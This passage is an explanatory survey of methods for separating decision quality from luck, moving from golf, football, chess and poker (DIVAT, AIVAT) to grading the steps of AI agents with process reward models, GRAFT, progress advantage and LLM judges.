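Both golfers took three strokes, so both totals are 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. The breakdown shows that A gained with the long shot and B with the recovery, but not whether B aimed badly, swung badly or was affected by a gust of wind.

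### Metrics that grade the choice

Fourth-down charts compare the options themselves. Baldwin and Burke both post them on X. Baldwin's chart lists the estimated chance of winning with each option and recommends the option with the highest chance. The regret is that highest chance minus the chance with the coach's choice, so it is the same whether a pass is caught or dropped. Burke's chart uses colour to show the best choice for every combination of field position and yards to gain, given the current score and time remaining, and a dot marks the actual play.

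Chess players get a similar grade for every move. The chess site Lichess uses the engine Stockfish to evaluate the position before and after a move, and grades the move by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning. This grade is a realised change, but in chess it also measures regret. A move always produces the position the player intended, so the luck term is zero. The engine's value for a position also assumes perfect play, so V(s) equals the value of the best move. The realised change, the advantage and the regret with a minus sign are therefore the same number, which is never above zero. Lichess explains that a move cannot improve a player's chances, because if a good move is available, the position was already good.

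Engines measure a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts these into a chance of winning with a formula based on real games:

chance of winning (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

By this formula, a mistake that loses 300 centipawns in an equal position cuts the player's chance of winning from 50 to 25 per cent. A mistake of the same size by a player who is nine pawns ahead cuts it only from 96 to 90 per cent. Lichess made the change because a loss of 300 centipawns can be disastrous or barely matter, depending on the position. It then converts the drop in winning chance into an accuracy score. A move that loses nothing scores 100 per cent, the mistake made nine pawns ahead scores about 75, and the one made in an equal position scores about 31.

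Someone can have a low average regret without choosing well, because some positions are easier than others. Lichess warns that a player whose opponent blunders early may score very high accuracy for the rest of the game, because most moves then keep the win. Stockfish can measure how good a move is, but not how hard it was to find.

### When realised change is the better measure

Realised change suits a reporter who wants to know which play decided a game. Donaldson's home run did more to win that game than any decision, and a measure that removed luck would not show this. Realised change is also useful when an analyst has a value for each state but no record of the options a player considered.

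More often, the reason is that the analyst wants to grade execution. In Frankfurt the coach decided to kick and the kicker missed, so the fairest grade for the kick is the luck term alone, 32.0 − 39.7 = −7.7. The full realised change of −7.9 also counts the coach's choice against the kicker. That makes little difference here, but an ordinary punt from the same spot would have lost 7.9 points through no fault of the punter.

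Grading the kicker also requires a different Q. Brill and colleagues adjust the chance of making the kick for the kicker's quality, which is right for judging a coach who has only that kicker to send out. But any kicker, good or bad, will average about zero when measured against his own success rate. To find out how good he is, an analyst has to compare him with an average kicker over many kicks, since a single miss may be due to the wind.

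Strokes gained meets both conditions. Its benchmark is the average professional, and Broadie had data on more than eight million shots from 2003 to 2010. He found that Tiger Woods beat the average field by 3.20 strokes a round, of which 2.08 came from shots of more than 100 yards and only 0.70 from putting. Many people, including the US Open winner Geoff Ogilvy, attributed Woods's dominance to his putting.

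These figures measure skill in hitting the ball only if choices hardly affect the differences between golfers. Broadie does not study strategy and assumes that tour professionals, who are among the best golfers in the world, choose their clubs and targets almost perfectly. Romer made no such assumption about football coaches and found that they made the same mistake year after year. If all professional golfers shared a mistake, strokes gained would not reveal it, because the mistake would be part of the benchmark.

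To separate choice from execution, an analyst needs a model that represents the intended shot and the error in hitting it separately. *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (2021) varies the size of one player's errors while holding the opponent's at the average level. The player's value in a rally is well above 50 per cent with perfect execution, about 50 per cent with average errors and below 50 per cent with larger ones. The same model can estimate how much the player would gain by always choosing the best shot, and how the best shot changes as the errors grow. A player who often misses may do better with a different target, so the grade for a choice depends on the player's accuracy.

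## Correcting results for luck with an imperfect value model

Poker researchers grade players by taking the real result and subtracting an estimate of the luck in it. With a perfect value model, this would give the same answer as adding a player's advantages to the starting value. With an imperfect model, errors in the estimated advantages become part of the total, but errors in the estimated luck average out to zero as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities of the chance events.

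For example, suppose a fair coin pays +10 for heads and −10 for tails, so a toss is worth 0 on average. A value model estimates the state after heads at +8 and the state after tails at −6. The average of the two is +1, so the estimated luck is 8 − 1 = +7 for heads and −6 − 1 = −7 for tails. Subtracting this estimate from the actual results leaves +3 and −3. A much worse model, with estimates of −8 for heads and +6 for tails, turns the results into +17 and −17.

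| Estimates (heads, tails) | Estimated luck | Corrected results | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | +10, −10 | 0 | 100 |
| +8, −6 | +7, −7 | +3, −3 | 0 | 9 |
| −8, +6 | −7, +7 | +17, −17 | 0 | 289 |
| +10, −10 (correct) | +10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is zero in every row because the luck is the estimate for the side that came up minus the average of the estimates for both sides, and these differences cancel across heads and tails. The estimates change only the variance, and therefore the number of tosses an evaluator needs for a given precision. The decent estimates cut that number to about an eleventh, and the bad ones almost triple it. Because the true gap between heads and tails is 20, any estimated gap between 0 and 40 gives a lower variance than no correction.

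This guarantee applies to averages, not to single results. Each toss in this game still scores +3 or −3 even though nobody makes a decision, so one corrected result is a poor grade for the play that produced it.

### DIVAT and AIVAT

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), proved that the correction works for any game or task in which some chance events have known probabilities. In poker, those events are the deals of the cards. The formula is

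corrected result = result − Σ [V(what happened) − Σ p(e) × V(e)]

The outer sum runs over the deals in a game. For each deal, V(what happened) is the estimated value after the card that was dealt. The inner sum averages the estimated value over every card e that could have been dealt, weighting each by its probability p(e).

The proof considers one deal at a time. Before the card is dealt, the expected value of V(what happened) is, by definition, the sum of p(e) × V(e), so the bracket averages zero whatever numbers V contains. This holds for every deal, however the players reached it, so the whole correction averages zero and the corrected results have the same mean as the real ones. The proof doesn't require knowing the players' strategies, which is useful when a player is human. Zinkevich and colleagues also showed that every unbiased correction has this form, and that using the true values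 for V gives the lowest possible variance.

Statisticians call the estimated luck a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the one they want to measure. With the best scaling, a control variate removes a share ρ² of the result's variance, where ρ is its correlation with the result. It removes 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 81 per cent at 0.9.

The poker version, DIVAT, takes its values from a simple betting rule written by an expert. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. When a program played itself, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets a hand, so an evaluator would need 5.7 times as many hands without the correction. In a match between the program and a human expert, the correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 7.2. Showing that the expert was the better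 player took about 800 hands using winnings alone, but only 100 with DIVAT.

DIVAT corrects only for the cards, but good poker players also randomise. They bluff with some weak hands and not others, and a bluff can come at a good moment by luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extends the correction to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, usually a computer program. The evaluator treats each choice like a card, subtracting the value of the action the program took and adding back the average value of the actions it might have taken. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program might have held, since an opponent who cannot see them would have acted the same way.

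In a million hands of no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips a hand, so one hand gave as much information as ten uncorrected hands. Correcting for the cards alone cut it by only 18 per cent. The value estimates came from a simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable.

Burch and colleagues also tested the correction in Leduc hold'em, a small game where the right answer was known. They used values that assumed a near-perfect opponent, although the real opponent called or raised at random. The program's true expected winnings were 0.694 chips a hand. The corrected average over 100,000 hands was 0.691, well within sampling error, and the standard deviation was still 75 per cent lower than without the correction.

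A player also cannot raise its average corrected score by exploiting flaws in the value model, because that average always equals its average real result. This matters for AI agents, which may find such flaws. But the correction does not fix flaws in how the result is measured, such as a test that a broken program can pass.

### What the evaluator must know, and when

If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the estimated luck no longer averages zero. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so a toss is worth +2. An evaluator who still assumes a fair coin and uses the estimates +8 and −6 gets a corrected result of +3 in 60 per cent of tosses and −3 in the rest, for an average of +0.6. With the correct values of +10 and −10, the corrected result is always zero, so the better value model increases the error from 1.4 to 2.

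The same problem arises in football. In Frankfurt, the 48 per cent chance of gaining three yards was an estimate. If the true chance was 55 per cent, the luck terms for going for it would average +1.2 percentage points. Subtracting them would understate the value of going for it by more than the 1.1-point gap between that choice and the field goal.

The evaluator must also choose the value model before seeing the results it will correct. Someone who sees how the coin lands first could use the bad estimates after heads, giving a corrected result of +17, and the decent ones after tails, giving −3. A fair bet would then seem to be worth +7 a toss on average.

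Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, did this deliberately with 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. They adjusted the values so that the corrected results varied least on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Poker players consider 10 immense, and one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting the values to a significance test instead, Kim and Sandholm could make it appear both that every player had won and that every player had lost.

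When the value model was trained properly, on hands other than those being corrected, it was merely unhelpful. The analysis had little training data and lacked Pluribus's action probabilities, and the standard error for Pluribus rose from 8.8 to 9.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Pluribus's developers, who had those probabilities, used AIVAT to reduce the standard error to 2.5. Pluribus had actually lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, but its result after the AIVAT correction was a win of 4.8.

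*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) proves that an evaluator may update the value model after every hand, as long as the values for each hand come only from earlier hands. In tests on Leduc hold'em with two value models that were wrong about the opponent, updating recovered between 77 and 79 per cent of the variance reduction that a perfect model would have added.

### Evaluating AI agents

Researchers already use AIVAT on language models that play poker. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays better than any human. They knew their own program's action probabilities but not those of the language models, so they corrected for the cards and for their program's choices. In big blinds per 100 hands:

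| Model | Chips won | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.05 | −17.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.94 | −20.35 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.34 | −16.04 |

GPT-5.4 won chips at almost six times the rate of a strong professional. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI might have held reduced that win rate to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for opponent choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4 turned it into a loss of 17.84. GPT-5.3 ranked sixth by chips but first after the corrections, though its lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller than the margin of error. GPT-5.4's hands cost $1,915, and getting the same precision without the corrections would have taken ten times as many hands, at a cost of about $19,000.

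Li and colleagues analysed 71,439 hands from 15 set-ups of language-model agents on the same platform, and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. *PokerSkill* (2026), which describes how such agents work, reports a factor of about 30. Li and colleagues also present a method that lets an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Without the correction, estimating an agent's winnings to within one big blind a hand took a median of 74 times as many hands. That figure relies on an approximate confidence interval, which gave false positives in about 12 per cent of simulated runs with corrected results, against a nominal 5 per cent. With an interval that has an exact guarantee, the correction reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37, because such an interval depends on the largest possible payoff as well as on the variance.

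Outside games, no evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 seems to correct the results of browsing, coding or customer-service agents in this way, although luck affects their scores too. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five models with ten random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices). Small early differences grew as the conversation went on, so scores on multi-turn tasks varied by up to about 3 per cent, which is enough to change the order of two similar models.

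Many of the chance events in such tests have knowable probabilities. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), for example, uses a language model to play the customer. It sets the temperature, which controls how random each reply is, to 0.7 for the customer and 0 for the agent. Most of the luck therefore comes from the simulated customer, which the evaluator controls. The evaluator can't list every possible reply, but can draw, say, 20 other replies from the simulator at the same point, score each with the value model, and use their average in place of the inner sum. The real reply comes from the same distribution as the other 20, so the difference still averages zero.

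The same procedure can correct for the agent's own sampling if the evaluator can restart the agent from the same state. This correction is useful for comparing two agents, because it removes the luck in which actions each agent happened to sample and keeps the quality of its policy. It should not be used to grade the decisions in a single run, because the sampled actions are the decisions being graded.

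With live websites and real people, nobody knows how likely a page is to fail or a customer is to lose patience. The evaluator can leave such events out of the correction, as AIVAT does with a human opponent's choices. This keeps the average correct but doesn't remove the noise from those events. Guessing the probabilities would repeat the error in the 60 per cent coin example.

How much an evaluator would save depends on how well the value model predicts the effect of a lucky reply. Researchers have not yet measured this for these agents, but they have used control variates for simpler evaluations. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) combines human verdicts on pairs of answers with cheap verdicts from an AI judge. The judge may be biased, because only its correlation with the humans, ρ, matters, and the share of human verdicts saved is ρ². *Evaluating LLMs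 When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) takes its control variates from the output of language models, because an evaluator can sample that output as often as necessary to find its average.

Giving every competitor the same luck avoids the need for a value model. In duplicate bridge, all the pairs play the same deals. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) similarly uses the same random numbers to generate text from different models, and finds that this can reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison. But *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that sharing random seeds helps only when results under the same seed tend to rise and fall together. For agents, that may stop being true once two runs take different paths. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies shared randomness in the training of language-model agents and gives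 an example where it does not reduce variance.

### Learning to tell skill from luck

When nobody knows the probabilities, an AI system can try to learn what was luck from experience. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly with a group of strangers but wins because her team-mate Megan is excellent. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make all of Alice's actions more likely in future. Before the game nobody knew how good Megan was, so the expected result was an even chance, and the win looks like an achievement. Afterwards, Megan's skill is plain, and a prediction that includes it would have been close to a certain win. The method therefore calculates

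credit for an action = result − V(state, hindsight)

where the hindsight is a summary, produced by a neural network, of what happened later in the game.

The hindsight must contain no information about the action beyond what the state provides. If it included Alice's brilliant pass, the prediction would rise because of the pass, and the method would count her skill as luck. To prevent this, another network predicts the action from the hindsight, and training penalises the hindsight whenever that prediction is better than one made from the state alone.

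Mesnard and colleagues tested the method on a simple choice task with random noise in the rewards. Heavy noise badly hurt the ordinary method but hardly affected theirs. But with very little noise, their method performed worse than it should have, because some information about the action leaked into the hindsight information and results that the agent earned were attributed to chance. With a complete leak, every action would get zero credit and the agent would learn nothing.

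Pan and Schölkopf estimate the luck term directly and require it to average zero over the possible next states, as it does in poker. Calculating that average depends on the probabilities of those states, which are usually unknown, so they train another model to sort what happens after each action into a small number of types and estimate how likely each type is. Adding the luck term improved the agents' play in simplified Atari games with random events and made no difference in games without them. But the luck term averages approximately zero only if the learned probabilities are close to the true ones.

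Both methods thus replace poker's known probabilities with a learned model, whose errors can shift the average score as well as add noise. The methods were built to train agents and were judged by how well those agents played. An evaluator who used them to score agents would need separate evidence that the corrected scores were right on average, for instance from a simulator with known probabilities.

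## Scoring the individual steps of an AI agent

A *process reward model* scores each step of an AI system's work, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final result. A step's score can show whether the step is correct or estimate how much it changes the chance of success. The two often agree, but a correct step can be useless, and a system can sometimes recover from a wrong one. Researchers developed both kinds of score for school mathematics before applying them to agents.

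### Origins in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model write solutions to grade-school problems line by line. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a line that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. The lines before it counted as correct, and that line and all later ones as incorrect. The researchers trained one scorer on 9,856 of these labels. They trained another on final answers alone, giving every line of a solution the same label depending on whether its answer was right. This second scorer estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which is a state value.

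Models trained with feedback on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as models trained on human-written solutions, with error rates of 16.6 and 14.8 per cent respectively. But more of their right answers came from faulty reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues trained models directly on final answers, at least 12.4 per cent of the solutions with right answers contained a mistake, against 3.8 per cent for the best method based on steps. They were also surprised that the scorer trained on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with its own training labels, though they warn that this may be specific to the problems they used. In a short arithmetic problem, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so a step's correctness closely matches its chance of success.

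For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95 per cent each scored 60 per cent. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each of 500 test problems gave the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, well above the result for a scorer trained on final answers. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both.

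Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts. A model called the completer finished each solution eight times from each line. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which estimates the state value if the completer continues from there. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. If the completer succeeds from some line 20 per cent of the time, the soft label averages 0.2, but the hard label is 1 in 83 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on hard labels for convenience, so it learned whether success was still possible, not how likely it was. Even so, when it chose among 256 solutions by a Llama model on a set of hard problems, it was right 44.5 per cent of the time, against 40.4 per cent for a scorer trained on final answers. Labels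 of this kind also depend on the number of rollouts and on which model completes them.

Neither label measures value added, because both describe the position after the step. A pointless line in an easy problem gets a high label, and a brilliant line in a nearly hopeless one gets a low label. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, describe a correction that Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024:

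score = success rate after the step + α × (helper's success rate after the step − helper's success rate before it)

The helper is a second model that also completes the solution, and α sets the weight of the bracketed term. That term is a realised change. In mathematics it is also an advantage, because the immediate result of writing a line, like that of making a chess move, doesn't depend on luck.

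Lee and colleagues avoid most of the rollouts. They measure how much a line raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer, then subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. This cut labelling time by 84 per cent and generated text by 98 per cent, and scorers trained on these labels were better at finding mistakes. However, the method needs a known right answer and suits arithmetic problems better than tasks with many acceptable outcomes.

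### Why agents are harder to score

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three obstacles to scoring agents in these ways. An agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file, so an evaluator often cannot return to an earlier state and try again. Users, websites and tools respond unpredictably, so the same action can lead to different states. And a run may contain hundreds of steps, and each would need its own rollouts or human label.

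This takes a lot of computation even in a simulator that allows restarts. If an evaluator has eight runs of 50 steps and wants seven more continuations from every state, it needs 2,800 extra continuations for a single task. The common training method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) avoids these extra continuations by giving every step in a run the same credit, based on the run's result minus the group's average result. A good step in a failed run therefore gets a bad grade, much as critics judged Belichick's fourth-down decision by its result.

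### Pooling runs that pass through the same state

GRAFT, a method from September 2026, uses the states that several runs already share. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, describe four steps:

1. Run the agent several times on one task. Record every state, action and next state, and whether each run succeeded.
2. Merge matching states, so that the runs form a graph with states as points and actions as arrows between them. If the environment describes its states in fixed text, the texts must be identical. Otherwise, numerical summaries of the states must be similar enough.
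3. Give each end state a value of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and pass these values backwards. Each earlier state gets the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each action and each response occurred. Repeat until the values stop changing.
4. Give each step a credit of γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is a discount of 0.99 that slightly favours early success.

Merging states works like Lindsey's baseball table, which pooled every half-inning that reached the same situation. Passing values backwards works like Romer's equation for football.

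In an invented example that ignores the discount factor, a shopping agent has four runs. From a page of search results, it can open product A, which suits the customer if the agent picks the right size, or product B, which doesn't suit the customer. It can also go from B to A.

| Run | Path | Result | Credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results → A → buy | Success | +0.17, +0.33 |
| 2 | Results → A → buy wrong size | Failure | +0.17, −0.67 |
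| 3 | Results → B → A → buy | Success | −0.17, +0.33, +0.33 |
| 4 | Results → B → buy | Failure | −0.17, −0.33 |

Three runs reached A and two of them succeeded, so A is worth 2/3. From B, one run moved to A and one failed, so B is worth half of 2/3, or 1/3. The search results are worth the average of A and B, or 1/2. Opening A therefore earns credit even in run 2, which failed, and opening B loses credit even in run 3, which succeeded. Simple averaging would have put B at 1/2, because one of its two runs succeeded. Passing values backwards corrects for run 3's luck in buying successfully from A, where only two in three purchases succeed.

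GRAFT's credit is the realised change in state value, so it equals the advantage only if an action always leads to the same next state. Suppose an agent in a state worth 0.5 calls a booking service. The service responds four times in five, and the new state is then worth 0.7. Otherwise it fails, and the new state is worth 0.2. The action value is 0.6 and the advantage is +0.1, but the credit is +0.2 when the service responds and −0.3 when it fails. Yao and colleagues state the need for a single next state in a footnote. Their proof that GRAFT's credit is at least as accurate as whole-run credit assumes both a deterministic environment and correct state values. Under those assumptions the credit has no error, so the proof is weak evidence for the credit's accuracy when the graph is built from a handful of runs.

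An evaluator could use the graph to remove this luck by averaging the values of all the states that followed the same action from the same state. This gives an estimate of Q(s,a), and so of the advantage. But this only helps when several runs took the same action in the same state and got different responses.

The complete method also blends in the average credit of later steps, as generalized advantage estimation does, and rescales the credits within each state to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The rescaled credits are no longer in percentage points, so if a state has two recorded actions, they score +1 and −1 whether the original gap between them was one point or fifty. That may suit training, but an evaluator who wants to know how large a mistake was needs the credit before rescaling.

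Yao and colleagues tested GRAFT by training agents with it. With a small Qwen model, the success rate was 97.4 per cent on simulated household tasks and 82.3 per cent in a simulated online shop, compared with 72.8 and 56.8 per cent for GRPO, which gives every step the same grade. Without the later-step credits, GRAFT still reached 96.1 per cent on the household tasks, but only 71.3 per cent when the researchers also removed the rescaling. This last version did no better than GRPO on the household tasks, though it did better in the shop. These figures don't measure how accurate the individual grades were.

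### Comparing a trained model with its reference

*Progress advantage*, which Oh and colleagues introduced in June 2026, requires no rollouts, labels or separate scorer. It uses a by-product of the way developers make agents. They usually start with a reference model and train it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference. The trained model tries to maximise the expected total of

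reward − β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the trained model's probability of choosing action a in state s, π_ref(a|s) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to bring reward, so the size of the increase is evidence of how good the action is.

The central proposition makes this exact. If the trained model is optimal for this objective, and the reference model gives every action some probability, then

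Q(s,a) − V(s) = β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

In each state, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^(Q(s,a)/β), then divides by the constant e^(V(s)/β) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

Suppose an agent can either check a booking before cancelling it, which has an action value of 0.8, or cancel at once, which has an action value of 0.6. The reference model chooses each half the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal trained model then checks first 88 per cent of the time. The formula gives +0.057 for checking first and −0.143 for cancelling at once, a difference of 0.2, which matches the difference between the two action values.

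Weighted by how often the trained model makes each choice, these scores average +0.033, whereas advantages in the usual sense would average zero. The difference arises because V here includes the penalty. It doesn't affect the ranking of actions within a state, but the average is higher in states where training changed the model more, which can distort comparisons between states or between whole runs.

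Random responses don't cause this problem for progress advantage. The model's probabilities are fixed before the customer replies or the website loads, and Q already averages over what may follow. In the booking-service example, the score would be the same whether the service responded or failed. Progress advantage therefore grades only the choice, while GRAFT's credit also includes the response.

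The difficulty is that this method assumes the trained model is optimal, or close to it. Oh and colleagues concede that this assumption is "barely falsifiable" for public models, because developers seldom publish their training details. Many developers also limit the change in each training update instead of using an explicit penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect, but they prove only that the trained model stays near the reference model, not that the ratio of probabilities equals an advantage. Developers also rarely release the exact reference model, so the experiments mostly use an earlier base model instead.

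Oh and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong reference by training a small model on two puzzle games. For each of 64 starting positions, they sampled 128 runs and used progress advantage to choose one. In Sokoban, where moves always work, the true reference selected a successful run every time, while the substitute beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Blending the substitute with the trained model recovered about 60 per cent of the difference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80 per cent of the time, all three references gave similar gains but fell far short of perfect selection. A good grade for decisions should produce part of that shortfall, because perfect selection in a game of chance also picks runs that succeeded by luck.

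### How well progress advantage works

A language model produces its actions as a series of *tokens*, or pieces of words, and each token gets its own score. An evaluator has to combine these into one score for the step or the run, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. Oh and colleagues chose the rule for combining scores that worked best for each task, which to a mild degree fits the value model to the results it will grade. They report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

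Their first test was best-of-8 selection, in which an agent attempts each task eight times and a scorer picks one attempt. The tasks came from BFCL (calling software tools over several turns), WebShop (the simulated online shop), AgentDojo (general tasks with tools) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service). The table gives success rates in per cent. The "best rival" is the best of six other scorers on that set of tasks. Three are trained reward models and three use the agent's own confidence.

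| Task and agent | Average attempt | One attempt, no random sampling | Best rival | Progress advantage | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Gemma 4 4B | 17.5 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 4B | 41.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5 9B | 26.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemma 4 4B | 38.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
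| AgentDojo, Qwen3.5 9B | 89.0 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline, Gemma 4 4B | 34.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5 9B | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Progress advantage beat every rival method in four of the eight comparisons, tied for first in two and lost narrowly in two. On average it closed about half the gap between a typical attempt and perfect selection. A simpler alternative is to run the agent once with random sampling switched off, so that it always takes its most likely action. Progress advantage, which requires paying for eight attempts and a scorer, did better than this single run in the shop and in airline service, equally well on BFCL and worse on AgentDojo.

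The second test was to predict whether a run had succeeded, using one run for each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model not specially trained as a scorer, to read each run and judge whether it had succeeded.

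| Agent | Airline: progress advantage | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: progress advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Progress advantage did better on airline tasks for three of the four agents, and Sonnet did much better on retail tasks for three of the four. The differences in the two near-ties could easily be chance, because an AUROC around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 runs and 0.05 with 114, even if half the runs succeed. The largest gaps, in both directions, are too big for sampling error to explain. Neither method is reliably better, so an evaluator would have to check which one works on the tasks being graded.

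A judge is also more practical because it needs only a record of the run, while progress advantage requires token probabilities from both a trained model and its reference. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish these probabilities. However, one model pair can score another model's runs. Gemma 4 4B and its reference predicted whether Qwen3.5 9B would succeed on the airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.754, slightly better than Qwen's own pair.

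The way a judge gives its scores also matters. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 27 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Their method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. A judge that gives a 60 per cent probability to 15 and a 40 per cent probability to 16 thus produces a score of 15.4. With a 20-level scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the successful run the higher score in 77.5 per cent of pairs, up from 73.1 per cent with the coarsest scale. Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the score to track progress during a run, because it tends to rise from one step to the next. This is weak evidence that the score can grade decisions, since a count of the steps would rise even more steadily.

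### Checking scores against labelled steps

A score that accurately predicts whether a run will succeed may still credit the wrong steps, so researchers compare step scores with human judgements. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 200 tasks that involved answering questions, searching the web, calling tools and serving customers, which produced 1,000 runs. Two human experts independently labelled each run's steps, 8,509 in all, as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful), and agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. The experts could see labels suggested by three AI models, which might have influenced them, but a separate group that relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions agreed with the original labels 84 per cent of the time.

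The labels mostly grade choices. If an agent follows a valid link and the page turns out to be missing, the step gets 0, although the chance of success may have fallen. The exception is that after a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that makes the best of a bad position therefore keeps getting −1, even though its regret would be zero. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but it also means that an estimate of value added can disagree with the labels without being wrong.

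Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6 per cent of steps and found the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 65.8 per cent of runs. On the same two measures, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 71.0 and 57.5 per cent, and the best open model scored 68.5 and 52.0 per cent. Based on the shares of correct steps in the data, a scorer that approved every step would get about 63 per cent of the labels right, or 59 per cent if the four types of task count equally, as they do in the models' scores. On the tool-calling tasks, that scorer would get about 77 per cent right, and only two of the 20 models clearly beat that.

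The models' most common fault was approving too many steps. The researchers looked closely at Gemini 3 Flash and the best open model, and both gave +1 to many steps that the experts had marked as neutral or wrong. Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise. The value of a search often depends on whether the agent later uses what it found, so a model that looks at the step alone has little evidence for judging it. Because of the bias towards approval, a −1 from one of these models is more informative than a +1.

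*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers on an easier task, choosing the better of two actions given the history of the run up to that point. It contains 984 such pairs, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Some pairs contain a known correct action and a different one that a model proposed at the same point. For others, a language model identified the first mistake in a failed run and wrote a correction. Because a task may have more than one good solution, three AI models checked whether the supposedly correct action was better, and people reviewed some of the disputed pairs. In a sample of 100, people agreed with the AI verdicts 96 per cent of the time.

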